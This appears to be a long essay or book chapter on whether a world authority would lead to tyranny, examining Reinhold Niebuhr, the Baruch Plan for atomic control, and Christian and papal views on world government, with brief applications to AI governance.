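Most of the premises are also true of national governments. Presidents and ministers are tempted by power, ruling parties are selfish, and a working state has more force than its citizens can resist. If these facts made tyranny likely, we should expect nearly every country to be a tyranny. Many countries, including Denmark, are not, so the argument must contain a mistake.

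Somebody who accepts the warning can reply that national governments have foreign rivals and stronger internal checks. Rivals are a weak explanation, since Denmark and North Korea both have foreign neighbors. Internal checks better explain the difference between the two countries. Niebuhr wrote in 1944 that "man's inclination to injustice makes democracy necessary", so he saw human nature as a reason to control governments rather than to do without them. He also noticed that modern democracies contain many classes with different interests, and that the groups in the middle often stop a conflict between rich and poor from becoming absolute. Such countries took a long time to develop both the institutions and the balance of groups.

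The objection therefore defeats the claim that human nature alone rules out a world authority. The remaining dispute is whether the authority's internal checks would be weak. Somin argues that they would be, because the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all grown at the expense of their states or provinces, especially in crises. These examples give little support to a warning about tyranny, since all three countries remained among the freest in the world. They do show that a written division of powers will not stop a central government from growing, which matters a great deal for any plan to keep a world authority harmless by giving it only one task.

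Even if a world authority could have checks as good as Denmark's, there would be no outside countries to help if those checks failed. When one country's checks fail, the rest of the world can carry on, and people learn from the failure. Germans rebuilt their democracy after 1945 while occupied by countries that had stayed free, and they designed their new constitution to avoid the weaknesses that Hitler had exploited. A world authority's checks should therefore meet a higher standard than a national government's, though how much higher depends on how easily people could recover from a failure.

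### States without a superior

The other serious objection is that great powers already have nobody above them. If unbalanced power leads to injustice, the argument also counts against a world of sovereign states. Without any world government, European empires ruled hundreds of millions of people who could neither vote against them nor appeal to anyone else.

Niebuhr accepted this completely. In *Discerning the Signs of the Times*, he compared the victorious great powers to absolute monarchs who claimed to be responsible only to God. The United Nations Charter states that its members "confer" the main responsibility for peace on the Security Council, but he thought everyone knew that the great powers had simply taken it. They had written the first draft, and the smaller nations had changed only details. Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist who had emigrated to the United States, reached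 much the same verdict in 1946. He wrote, as Koenig-Archibugi recounts, that the veto placed the five permanent members above the law of the United Nations and gave the organization "the mark of an autocratic regime".

Great powers restrain one another to some extent, and a single authority would not face that restraint. Niebuhr called a balance of power "a kind of managed anarchy" that breaks down in the end, because no state is ever satisfied with its position, and when one tries to improve it, the others feel threatened. He remarked in 1945 that the world could expect less security than ancient Rome had provided, simply because it had three centers of power and Rome had one. The balance between the United States and the Soviet Union then lasted for more than forty years without a direct war between them. This does not refute Niebuhr, who had said that such a peace might hold for some decades,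 but it shows that a balance of power can last long enough to make managing it well worthwhile.

The harm done by anarchy among states depends a good deal on their weapons. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals need a ruler to save them from a war of all against all, but he did not conclude that states need one. He wrote that kings are always ready to fight one another but protect their subjects' work, so ordinary people can live tolerably. That reasoning is much weaker when a war could destroy whole countries within hours. In 1942 Niebuhr already thought that an interdependent world must become a political community or its tools would become "instruments of mutual annihilation".

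The political theorist Miriam Ronzoni, whose work Koenig-Archibugi discusses, explains why people who oppose domination still disagree about a world state. They want to bring informal power under rules, which is a reason to create an authority strong enough to constrain the great powers. They also want to avoid concentrating power, which is a reason not to create one. And they want active citizens who watch their rulers, which is easier in smaller communities. Ronzoni thinks many writers reach a firm conclusion only because they consider just one or two of these aims.

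Those who repeat the warning about tyranny usually neglect the power that states already have over one another, and the federalists of the 1940s usually neglected the danger of concentrating power. Both sides also tended to treat anarchy and world government as the only choices. Somin argues that a few major powers can solve most shared problems by agreement, and his best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states cut their use of ozone-destroying chemicals. But a country that kept making those chemicals gained only a little money, while one that secretly built a decisive weapon might gain power over all the others. The parties to an agreement against such a weapon would therefore want inspectors and a way to punish cheating. They would be creating a limited world authority, and would have to decide who could restrain it.

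## Moral and constitutional checks on central power

Niebuhr wanted both constitutional and moral checks on the few great powers that would form the core of a world order. Constitutional checks are rules and rights that let others limit the powerful, while moral checks are habits of self-criticism among the powerful themselves. He thought a strong center could bring order by itself, but would bring justice only if it faced both kinds of check. He took the idea from domestic democratic government, and after Hiroshima he had to think about how to restrain the only country with the atomic bomb.

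### Why injustice makes democracy necessary

Niebuhr thought the usual defense of democracy, that ordinary citizens are wise and decent enough to rule themselves, was only half of the case. "Man's capacity for justice makes democracy possible," he wrote in the foreword to *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, "but man's inclination to injustice makes democracy necessary."

People can settle some of their quarrels without force and roughly agree on what is fair, which makes democracy possible. They also need democracy, because no ruler is good enough to hold power that others cannot check. Those who forget that people are inclined to injustice overlook how easily a free society can fall into disorder, and its citizens may then accept a tyrant to restore order.

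The maxim is harder to apply to the world than to a nation. A world authority would need checks at least as much as a national government does, but checks work best where people trust one another enough to accept losing a vote, and Niebuhr thought the peoples of the world had little such trust. Democracy might therefore be hardest to achieve at the level where it was most needed. Niebuhr did not state the problem this way, but he faced it in 1942 when he considered how much say small nations should have.

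### Votes and power

Niebuhr saw a risk of tyranny if the great powers went unchecked, and of anarchy if small nations made decisions they could not enforce. If fifty small states outvoted a great power and ordered it to withdraw its troops from a neighboring country, they could not make it obey. If it refused, other states would learn that they could ignore such orders too. If the great powers decided everything, they could enforce their decisions, but the small states would live under rules they had no part in making and could not object when the great powers exempted themselves. Giving each state votes in proportion to its strength would write the dominance of the strong into law, and giving weak states more votes than that would again lead to orders nobody could enforce. As Jeremy Sabella explains in *The Peril and Promise of World Community*, Niebuhr thought world institutions would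 have to keep shifting between gathering enough power to be effective and limiting it to avoid tyranny.

Niebuhr objected to how Washington was running the wartime alliance, though he offered no formula for allocating votes. The Roosevelt administration often dealt with Britain and Russia jointly but with its other partners one at a time, and he saw little sign of a democratic process developing among the allies. A small state that negotiates alone cannot join forces with others in the same position. Colonies and undeveloped countries had no bargaining power, which he considered part of the problem.

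He thought outside checks would be easier to arrange if the great powers also had strong checks at home on their imperial impulses. But he did not want peace to wait until every country was a democracy, a delay he said would mean "decades of further purgatory".

The dilemma is milder if small states have a right to refuse rather than a right to command. Fifty states that cannot force a great power to act may still be able to withhold their ports, uranium or signatures. But a right to refuse can also protect a state that breaks the rules, and this became one of the main disputes over atomic energy.

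### How great powers might come to accept limits

By 1944 Niebuhr had argued that the great powers might accept constitutional limits because they could not otherwise keep the peace among themselves. His argument did not depend on their sense of fairness, since he thought great nations were usually too proud to understand that their power might endanger others.

Europe and Asia lay between the great powers, their governments broken and economies in chaos. If the chaos continued, each power would try to organize these regions, partly because it feared that another would do so first. Dividing the continents into spheres of influence would only delay a clash, because no dividing line could cover every area or restore healthy economic life. The great powers therefore needed a common plan for recovery, and they could not carry one out without the smaller nations. Niebuhr thought such a plan would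 inevitably give those nations legal means to protect their rights and use what power they had.

The argument suits his view of human nature because it requires nobody to be unselfish. The powers mostly took the course he had hoped they would avoid and divided Europe, though without the war he expected. Small nations in the east gained almost no protection, as the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising showed in 1956.

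His argument worked better in the west. In 1947, under the Marshall Plan, the United States offered European governments money for recovery and asked them to draw up the program themselves, and sixteen did so together. Hamish Stirling (2020), in *Reinhold Niebuhr and the Nuclear Dilemma*, notes that Niebuhr praised the plan for uniting prudent self-interest with concern for others. The Americans wanted prosperous allies against the Soviet Union, so those allies had something to bargain with. The Soviet leaders relied on obedience in Eastern Europe and had the troops to enforce it.

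### Self-criticism among the powerful

Niebuhr thought no constitutional check on the great powers would be fully adequate, so he also wanted the strongest possible moral restraints. In 1944 he compared how well Russia, Britain and America could supply them.

He expected Russia to have the most trouble because its creed was that capitalist powers had evil intentions and that a country that had been through the revolution was innocent. It also lacked the free institutions through which a sensitive minority can act as a nation's conscience. He said the trouble was not due to its being communist or materialist. He rated Britain highest, because it needed world security more than America did and had longer experience of using power. That was generous, given how Britain was ruling India. Britain's free institutions gave critics at home a hearing, but the people of India had no vote in British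 elections.

He thought Americans swung between disowning the responsibilities of power, for fear of being corrupted, and showing "an adolescent pride of power". He warned that inexperience doesn't guarantee virtue and makes it harder to attain.

Niebuhr tried to supply some of this self-criticism himself. Ian Van Dyke, in *‘Serenity’ in an Uncertain Age*, finds that Niebuhr cautiously supported the atomic bombings as the culmination of total war, yet complained in September 1945 of "an orgy of the most nauseous self-righteousness" among Americans. In an *Editorial Note*, Niebuhr (1946) reported that a committee of theologians wanted American Christians to fund relief in Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a sign of guilt. When some Christians objected to expressing guilt toward an enemy, he answered that Americans had to defend justice "even though we were not righteous enough to do it". That August,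 in *The Conflict Between Nations and God*, Niebuhr (1946) listed his grievances against the Russians, then admitted that Americans could not be sure whether they were more righteous "or merely stronger", and added that some of their strength came from the bomb.

In the same editorial, Niebuhr described a dispute that shows more clearly how much such criticism can achieve. Congress was considering one bill that favored military control of atomic energy and another, from Senator Brien McMahon, that favored a civilian commission. Scientists and universities backed McMahon, but Niebuhr expected the military side to win unless the public took up the issue. The public did, and President Truman signed McMahon's bill in August 1946. Free institutions had let critics defeat the army and win a better arrangement for Americans. But foreigners had no vote, and the same law severely restricted sharing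 atomic information with other countries, including Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

### Four objections to outlawing the bomb

Ten weeks after Hiroshima, Niebuhr (1945) argued in *The Atomic Issue* that nobody could lock away the secret of the bomb or entrust it to an international commission. The science was widely known, and he estimated that capable engineers in any nation could work out the rest in eighteen months to three years, though the Soviet Union took four. Many people wanted to outlaw the bomb before other nations built it, and Niebuhr gave four objections to that plan.

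1. Earlier bans on particular weapons had a poor record. Nations had tried to outlaw submarines, balloons and gas, and only the ban on gas had held. Niebuhr thought this was because gas had turned out to be of little use in modern war.
2. A ban would need inspectors in every physics laboratory, every mining operation and almost every type of factory. Such scrutiny presupposed an eventual conflict and would increase mistrust, and a report of cheating, whether certain or only probable, might start the war it was meant to prevent.
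3. No ban could treat both sides equally, because nations that had learned to make the bomb would still know how.
4. A ban would at most keep the bomb out of the opening of a major war. Nations could still build and use it before the war ended.

The point about gas is the least convincing. Germany had nerve gases that the Allies lacked, and its leaders held back at least partly because they feared retaliation. Gas may have gone unused because both sides could punish its use, rather than because it was useless.

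The objection that inspection can increase mistrust also applies to inspecting data centers for AI. Inspectors are more likely to find a missing drum of ore or a locked room than a bomb, and a frightened government will assume the worst. But inspection does not always increase mistrust. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, and relations kept improving. Relations had begun to improve before the inspectors arrived, however, so the case also fits Niebuhr's belief that no plan would work until the two sides had narrowed the gulf between them.

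He did not think world government offered a way out either. He argued that an authority would be easier to build over ten great powers of roughly equal strength than over two. If one of the ten breaks the rules, the other nine have 90 percent of the force, but with only two powers the sides are even, and enforcing the rules means a world war.

The remaining option was an act of trust. Niebuhr suggested that the United States might offer to share the secret while reopening all its disputes with Russia. It could found international laboratories to explore every use of nuclear physics, "with the military possibilities neither emphasized nor suppressed", or it could publish what it knew. Shared laboratories would partly meet his objection about unequal knowledge, because scientists from both sides would learn the same things, but they would not stop anyone from building bombs at home. Niebuhr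 admitted that no government would dare to make such an offer at the time, because people respond less to a huge distant danger than to a small quarrel in front of them.

Niebuhr's proposals kept changing over the next few months. Lovin points out that in "The Myth of World Government" (March 1946), he mentioned transferring America's knowledge of the bomb to "some kind of world judicatory", a body with the standing of a court. Lovin suggests that Niebuhr already knew of the Baruch Plan, but Baruch did not present it until June. By April 1, Niebuhr thought that handing the secret to the United Nations had become "a political impossibility", because it meant sharing it with Russia. He now wanted the United States to promise never to use the bomb first and to destroy its stockpile as proof of good faith, which would require no negotiation or inspection. But the Americans would still have known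 how to make more bombs, so his last two objections applied to the promise as much as to a ban.

### The Baruch Plan

Two weeks before that editorial, five consultants to the State Department had finished a more detailed scheme, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, and Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants and the State Department committee that received their report saw little hope in an agency with "merely police-like powers" over national programs. They preferred an international agency that carried out the dangerous work itself.

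The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a United Nations commission on June 14, 1946. In the speech, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could research atomic explosives. Baruch thought it had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognize misuse.

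This arrangement partly answers Niebuhr's worry about inspection. Inspectors have to judge what each uranium plant is for when states may run their own, but if only the Authority may run one, any other plant is a violation whatever its stated purpose. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden plants, but would have fewer ambiguous findings to argue over.

Baruch also demanded swift and certain punishment for violations, with no veto to protect the violator. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the controls were working.

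Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The sociologist Edward Shils, in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, followed the talks until they collapsed in 1948. These were the main differences that remained:

| Issue | American plan | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
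| Inspection | The Authority's staff have broad access | Inspectors make periodic visits, normally to plants that governments have declared, and investigate suspected violations |
| Punishment | The Security Council acts without a veto | The great powers keep their veto |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up once controls work | The United States destroys them within ninety days of a ban, with or without a control treaty |
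| Weapons research | Only the Authority may do it | Nobody may do it |

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* records that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for keeping the American nuclear monopoly. He had a point about timing, because in the early stages the Soviet Union would have opened its mines to foreigners and stopped work on a bomb while the Americans still held theirs. If the plan had broken down halfway, only the United States would have had the bomb. Shils faulted the Americans for never working out a timetable that protected both sides during the transition. But he did not think all Soviet fears were reasonable. Soviet leaders also did not want foreigners to see how their people lived, or their people to meet foreigners.

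The veto brought back Niebuhr's dilemma of 1942. The Security Council then had eleven members and could act on seven votes unless one of the five permanent members objected. The veto allowed the Soviet Union to block any punishment for its own violations, but removing it would have allowed seven members to order action against the Soviet Union, whose leaders knew that the majority was usually hostile. The Canadian delegate, General Andrew McNaughton, told the commission that removing the veto would change little, because "the use of force against a great power means war". Shils agreed, arguing that states that felt threatened by a violator would fight even without a Council vote, and that a violator strong enough to resist would fight despite one. He thought the Americans should have conceded the point, and he attributed their refusal partly to "obstinate pride".

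The commission adopted the plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A newspaper report from that day in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* adds that Gromyko considered it a violation of the Charter. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan itself in the Security Council, and the Energy Department history in OSTI's *international control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947. A better offer might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had begun a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

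Three weeks before the vote, Niebuhr and thirty-one other sponsors of his journal, *Christianity and Crisis*, published a joint statement, *Toward a Christian Approach to International Issues* (1946). They supported international control, rejected the Soviet alternative as "neither morally nor politically feasible", and said the United States should be ready to bargain over the timetable. If the talks failed, they wanted Americans to resist any temptation to start a preventive war.

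The same statement contains the bluntest warning about tyranny that Niebuhr signed in these years. The sponsors wrote that without a minimal world community, a world government "would degenerate into world tyranny". They evidently did not think this ruled out a powerful international body for a single technology, but they did not explain why such a body would be safe. Baruch's Authority would have controlled the most destructive weapon in existence, in a world with no more community than before.

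### Restraint without a rival

Niebuhr's checks address the danger he diagnosed fairly well when a group of great powers is in charge, but poorly when a single authority is. His constitutional check depended on great powers that feared one another and therefore needed the help of smaller states. An authority with no equal would have less reason to bargain with anyone.

Niebuhr's later work on nuclear weapons does not fill this gap. The historian Campbell Craig argues that the hydrogen bomb made Niebuhr's realism untenable, because someone who expects conflict between states to continue can offer no hope once such a conflict could destroy everyone. Stirling replies that Niebuhr always wanted statesmen to look for interests their countries shared with others. In *The Structure of Nations and Empires*, Niebuhr recalled that European rulers who could not agree on religion had agreed not to interfere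 in one another's lands, and that toleration slowly grew from there. He hoped that the Americans and Soviets could live together similarly, since neither would survive a nuclear war. Stirling's reading is convincing, but Niebuhr was now relying on two powers' fear of each other, and a single world authority would have no rival to fear.

The moral check has a different weakness. Niebuhr thought proud people hide their pride from themselves, so the rulers who most need humility are the least likely to see that they do. His case for free institutions is stronger, because they protect critics even if the majority is not humble. But he was thinking of nations with elections, newspapers and churches. Baruch said only that the Authority's staff should be competent and, as far as possible, international, and did not say who could dismiss its managers. He listed five offenses, including interference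 with the Authority, but none covered abuse of power by the Authority itself. He left the limits on its power to a future charter.

One feature of Baruch's plan did fit Niebuhr's diagnosis, because it did not depend on anyone's virtue. Baruch wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no country could get them all by seizing those on its own soil. But he estimated that a country could make a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so spreading the plants would also have helped countries that wanted to cheat.

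The Authority's advantage in knowledge would have been even harder to check. As the only body allowed to study atomic explosives, it would have known more than anyone who wanted to question its judgment about which activities were dangerous. The Soviet proposal to ban all weapons research would have removed that advantage, but inspectors might then have failed to recognize a secret program. Niebuhr's international laboratories would have given many governments scientists able to challenge the Authority, but the same scientists could have helped those governments build a bomb.

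## Christian thinkers for and against a world authority

Niebuhr never worked out how to restrain an authority that had no rival. Many other Christian writers on world order shared his low view of human nature but still wanted such an authority, and some of the plainest warnings about tyranny came from its supporters.

### What the American churches asked for

The Federal Council of Churches spoke for most of the older Protestant denominations in the United States. John Foster Dulles, later Secretary of State, led its commission on the postwar order. In 1942 the Council declared that unrestrained national sovereignties must give way to "a higher and more inclusive authority". Time magazine reported that a church conference in Ohio that March looked forward to "a world government of delegated powers".

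Fagley, who quoted the Council's declaration in 1946, traced the idea to a 1937 church conference at Oxford that had called for an end, at least in part, to absolute sovereignty. He described world government and world community as twin goals of the churches, and compared them to Paul's instructions to obey the authorities and to love one's neighbor. He objected to the federalists because they relied on government alone. He thought nations might manage an inspection system for the worst weapons first, if they also built trust by working together on other problems.

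Dulles's commission asked for much less in its *Six Pillars of Peace* (1943). It wanted the wartime allies to keep cooperating and to bring in neutral and enemy nations in due course. It also wanted international control of armaments and eventual autonomy for subject peoples. Church resolutions required very little of the people who wrote them, and ten years later Dulles was running American foreign policy through military alliances and the threat of nuclear retaliation. Still, the best-organized Protestants of the 1940s did not think that human sin ruled out an authority over nations.

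### Four thinkers close to Niebuhr

John C. Bennett taught with Niebuhr at Union Theological Seminary, helped him edit *Christianity and Crisis*, and published *Christian Realism* in 1941. He agreed with Niebuhr about sin but was more interested in what churches could usefully recommend. In *Christian Ethics and Social Policy* (1946), he proposed that churches agree on "middle axioms", goals more specific than "love your neighbor" but less specific than legislation. He had in mind goals such as American support for an organized international order, and he kept them modest because of human sin.

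The Swiss theologian Emil Brunner was more pessimistic about government in general. In *The Divine Imperative* (1932) he wrote that a state holds together by compulsion, which is "contrary to love" and sinful in itself. If he was right, a world authority would be sinful, but so is every existing state, and Brunner thought Christians had to live and serve within such orders anyway. His *Justice and the Social Order* (1943) is more helpful here. He argued there that a just state grows from below, from families and local communities that have rights of their own, and that a totalitarian state is unjust because it treats those rights as something it grants.

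Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian and Methodist lay preacher, made an argument closer to the warning about tyranny. In *Christianity and History* (1949), he warned readers not to put their faith in human nature. In a later essay on the balance of power, he drew on Fénelon, a French archbishop under Louis XIV, who thought no state with overwhelming power could be trusted to behave moderately for long. Butterfield had a dominant nation in mind, but the reasoning applies to any body with nothing to balance it.

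Another of Butterfield's arguments, however, is close to the federalists' case for a common judge. He thought that two powers desperate to avoid war could still fall into a terrible one, because neither could be sure of the other's intentions. But he preferred patient diplomacy and a balance of power, and he thought the worst danger came from nations convinced of their own righteousness.

Martin Wight, an Anglican who had refused military service in the Second World War, observed in *Systems of States*, published posthumously in 1977, that most earlier groups of independent states had ended in a single empire. Qin conquered the other warring states of China by 221 BC, and Rome eventually absorbed the Greek cities. Wight asked whether we should expect every such system to end this way. There are too few cases to say, and the European states defeated each would-be conqueror from Philip II to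 Hitler. But if the pattern is real, refusing to found a world authority by agreement might only mean getting one later by conquest.

Butterfield and Wight also founded the English School of international relations. Its main idea is an international society, a group of states that accept common rules and practices, such as diplomacy and treaty law, with no government above them. Hoskins (2016), in *Reinhold Niebuhr and International Society*, argues that Niebuhr's "world community" was an early attempt at this idea. Hoskins also notes that the school's later members dropped the founders' religious basis.

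The case against world government did not weaken when later thinkers dropped the religion. Hedley Bull, the leading thinker of the next generation, made Somin's point that a world government would leave people nowhere to flee in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). But an international society has trouble with a great power that ignores the rules, because the other members can only protest, bargain or fight.

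### A Navy chaplain and a prophesied ruler

H. H. Lippincott, a retired Navy chaplain, gave the most sweeping version of the warning in Christianity Today in 1958, in an attack on churchmen who supported world government. Adapting Daniel Webster, he wrote that such a government will mean to govern well, "but it will mean to govern". He thought frightened people always call for a strong man, that power would turn whoever got it into a tyrant, and that nobody had offered "a single guarantee of safety". He was wrong on the last point, because the Chicago committee had published a constitution with a bill of rights ten years earlier, though that constitution might not have worked.

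Lippincott also feared that a democratic world government would leave Christians a helpless minority. He counted 800 million communists, "all militant atheists", 700 million Muslims, and almost a billion Indians, Chinese and other Asians. These figures are poor. He could reach 800 million communists only by including most of China's people, whom he then counted again among the Asians, and by treating Polish Catholics as atheists. But he fairly acknowledged that Western countries then dominated the United Nations and used its procedures to block what they disliked, and he asked why anyone should expect a different majority to behave better. The same reasoning gave the rest of the world grounds to distrust a United Nations run by the West.

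In the article, Lippincott also quoted at length from what he said was a 1902 piece in *Harper's Magazine*, which predicted that a handsome and always victorious leader would sweep aside parliaments and build an empire. The words are very close to a passage in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations*, which Harper & Brothers published in New York that year. Wells was making fun of people who expected such a man, and went on to say that nothing of the sort would happen, except perhaps as an interlude. He later became the best-known English-language advocate of a world state.

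Many American evangelicals feared a world ruler because of what they read in the Bible. In Revelation 13, a beast receives authority over every tribe and nation, and nobody may buy or sell without its mark. John Nelson Darby, an Anglo-Irish preacher, taught in the nineteenth century that such passages describe events still to come, and the notes in the Scofield Reference Bible of 1909 spread this reading across the United States. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), Hal Lindsey connected the beast's empire with the European Common Market. In the *Left Behind* novels, which began in 1995, the Antichrist becomes secretary-general of the United Nations. The theme has since appeared in arguments about AI.

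This belief differs from Niebuhr's argument in ways that matter for policy. Niebuhr described a danger that people could reduce by dividing power and protecting critics. A believer in the prophecy expects the ruler to come whatever people do, so a better charter would not reassure him, and a popular plan for peace might alarm him more than an unpopular one. He also has a hope that Niebuhr could not offer, because in Revelation the beast rules for only forty-two months before God destroys it. Someone who rejects this reading of scripture has no reason to accept the forecast but can still agree with Niebuhr about power.

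Other Christians read the beast as imperial Rome, or as any empire that demands worship. On that reading, the passage supports Niebuhr's view of rulers who claim God's place, but does not give a date or office that would identify them.

### Whether law can help to make a community

The theologian Daniel Day Williams, in *The Kingdom of God and the Kingdoms of This World*, argued that Niebuhr and Brunner were right that sin affects every struggle for power, but drew a false conclusion from it. Niebuhr denied that power was evil in itself, but in Williams's view he in effect treated all self-assertion as sinful and all conflict as evil. Williams thought some conflict does people good. A child needs some coercion from his parents to grow up, and an employer who has to bargain with a union may learn how his own factory works.

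Williams's most important reply to Niebuhr concerned law. Niebuhr had said that a government cannot create a community, just as a head cannot create a body. Williams answered that laws reflect a community but also change it. New York had recently outlawed discrimination in hiring, and officials had settled hundreds of cases without going to court. He thought the law worked partly because employers learned from it that discrimination was wrong as well as forbidden. He concluded that creating an international political order was a task for Christians, and that working at it "is Christian realism".

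He also gave an example that counted against his own argument. California's laws against Asian immigrants began with one school board and agitation by labor leaders, and the laws then helped keep the prejudice alive. A world authority that made unjust laws could spread similar contempt worldwide.

He also admitted that law expresses a public conscience only where the public helps make it. New York had an elected legislature, and nearly everyone who disliked the new law accepted the state's right to pass it. A new world authority would have to earn that acceptance first. Williams showed that Niebuhr's picture of the head and the body was too simple, but all his examples come from places that already had a government people obeyed.

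### Maritain's world society

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain addressed the problem in the last chapter of *Man and the State* (1951), which grew out of lectures at the University of Chicago. He admired the Chicago committee and agreed that lasting peace required a world political organization, but he distinguished two ways of conceiving of one.

Maritain distinguished two forms of world government. One would put a single government on top of the existing states and give it their powers. He rejected this because he thought it would repeat the old dream of universal empire, and that a democratic empire of many nations would be no better than earlier ones. The other was a political society of the world's peoples, in which each nation would keep its own political life and a common government would serve them all. He held that a state is only one part of a political society and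 exists to serve the rest, and that no state, including a world state, is properly sovereign.

Maritain thought such a society had to come before its government and would need far more than a treaty. People would have to want to live together and be ready to make sacrifices for strangers, including, in rich countries, a lower standard of living. He expected this to take a long time. Meanwhile, he proposed a small council of wise and independent people who would give up their national citizenship and advise the world without any power to command it. Such a council would be hard to turn into a tyranny, but governments could ignore it, as they often ignore the popes.

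Maritain and Niebuhr agreed much more than the labels "for" and "against" suggest. Both thought a world community had to exist before a world government, and both expected a government without one to become an empire. Niebuhr doubted that such a community would ever exist, while Maritain thought people had a duty to build it.

### The popes and the public authority

John XXIII issued the letter *Pacem in Terris* in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. In it he argued that every society needs a public authority suited to its common good, meaning the conditions that allow all its members to live well. He thought the problems of peace and security now covered the whole world, and that separate states could no longer solve them, however good their intentions, because they were legally equal and none could direct the others. He concluded that the moral order itself required a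 public authority that could act everywhere.

John XXIII attached two main conditions to a world authority. First, all nations must set it up by agreement, because one imposed by force would probably serve the strong, or at least appear to. Second, it must respect subsidiarity, the principle that higher bodies should do only what lower ones cannot do for themselves. Pius XI had given that principle its best-known form in 1931, when Mussolini's government was absorbing independent associations in Italy. John XXIII extended it to the world authority, which was to deal with problems too large for any state and create conditions in which states, groups and individuals could do their own work more safely. He hoped the United Nations might grow into this role, and he wanted the protection of human rights to be a basic aim.

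Niebuhr reviewed the letter in *Christianity and Crisis* that May, next to a more favorable article by Bennett. He found the pope's outlook closer to Pelagius than to Augustine. Pelagius, an early fifth-century monk, taught that people can choose the good by their own effort, and Augustine opposed him. Niebuhr complained that John XXIII wrote as if people could build and rebuild communities at will through justice and love. He had made the same objection to the federalists seventeen years earlier.

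Later popes kept the proposal but dwelt more on its dangers. Benedict XVI, in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), called for "a true world political authority" to work on disarmament, food security, migration and repair of the economy after the financial crash, among other tasks. He wanted it to have effective power and to secure compliance with its decisions. But he also made the tyranny argument, writing that the governance of globalization needed subsidiarity and several layers so as not to produce "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature".

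Francis was warier still. In *Laudate Deum* (2023), a letter on the climate, he warned against confusing cooperation among nations with a world authority concentrated in one person or an elite with too much power. He wanted instead more effective world organizations that could protect the common good and some basic rights. In his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, he urged nations to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI.

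### What Leo XIV asks for

Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, which discusses AI at length, in May 2026. He returned to its themes on October 30 at a Vatican meeting of researchers that was sponsored in part by the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with the dangers of AI. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, made five points. The last, which he considered perhaps the most urgent, was that the main ethical principles for AI are already known and the world now needs institutions able to put them into practice, especially effective international ones.

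The pope asked for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). People should be able to examine decisions about AI, challenge them where necessary and obtain remedies for harm.

Leo asked for less than Benedict did. He spoke of institutions in the plural, and in that passage he did not ask for a single authority over states or for the power to make states comply. Nor did he propose that an international body license or build AI systems. His conditions would still apply to such a body. If anyone harmed by a decision about AI should be able to challenge it, then people harmed by an international regulator's decision should be able to challenge that too.

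Earlier in the speech, Leo said that nobody should delegate to machines decisions about life, liberty and the use of force, and that officials who enter a person on a list of suspects or in a border database may reduce him to a piece of data. An authority that searched for hidden AI projects would have good reason to keep lists of suspects and to use AI to compile them. Leo's rule would also require human beings to remain answerable for what the authority did to the people on those lists.

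Leo also urged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons. An authority founded by consent would have to begin with negotiations like these, in which a few unwilling powers can limit everyone else to a weak agreement.

### Where the two sides disagree

The popes do not deny Niebuhr's main premise. John XXIII wanted a world authority to be founded by consent because he expected the strong to use an imposed one for themselves. Niebuhr agreed with the popes that the world needs more order than separate states can supply, but they disagreed about what follows from that need. John XXIII reasoned that if the common good requires an authority, people are obliged to create one. Niebuhr thought the need did nothing to make such an authority possible or safe.

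This disagreement reflects an older one over why governments exist. Augustine taught in *The City of God* that God did not intend people to rule over one another and that such domination began with sin. Thomas Aquinas held that some people would have directed others even if nobody had ever sinned, because any group with a common purpose needs somebody to coordinate it. A follower of Aquinas would therefore think a world without a common authority lacks something natural and good, while a follower of Augustine would see a world authority as another sinful ruler, perhaps a necessary one, with more force than any before it.

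Each description fits some of what governments do. Catholic teaching is more persuasive about coordination, as when an office decides how laboratories should measure and report dangerous abilities in AI systems and most of the people involved want a common standard. Niebuhr is more persuasive about coercion, such as shutting down a data center against the will of the host country's government. A single body might well do both, and its founders would naturally talk mostly about coordination.

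### Whether subsidiarity and consent can bind a central power

Subsidiarity can restrain a central power only if somebody other than that power decides when lower bodies are unable to do a job. The European Union's members wrote subsidiarity into its treaties at Maastricht in 1992, and since 2009 national parliaments have been able to object when they think a proposed law breaks it. If enough of them object, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it may then go ahead.

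Parliaments reached that threshold three times in the first ten years. The Commission withdrew one proposal, on the right to strike, but denied that the proposal violated subsidiarity. It kept the other two, on a European prosecutor and on workers posted abroad. In the three decades after Maastricht, the Union's Court of Justice struck down no law for violating subsidiarity.

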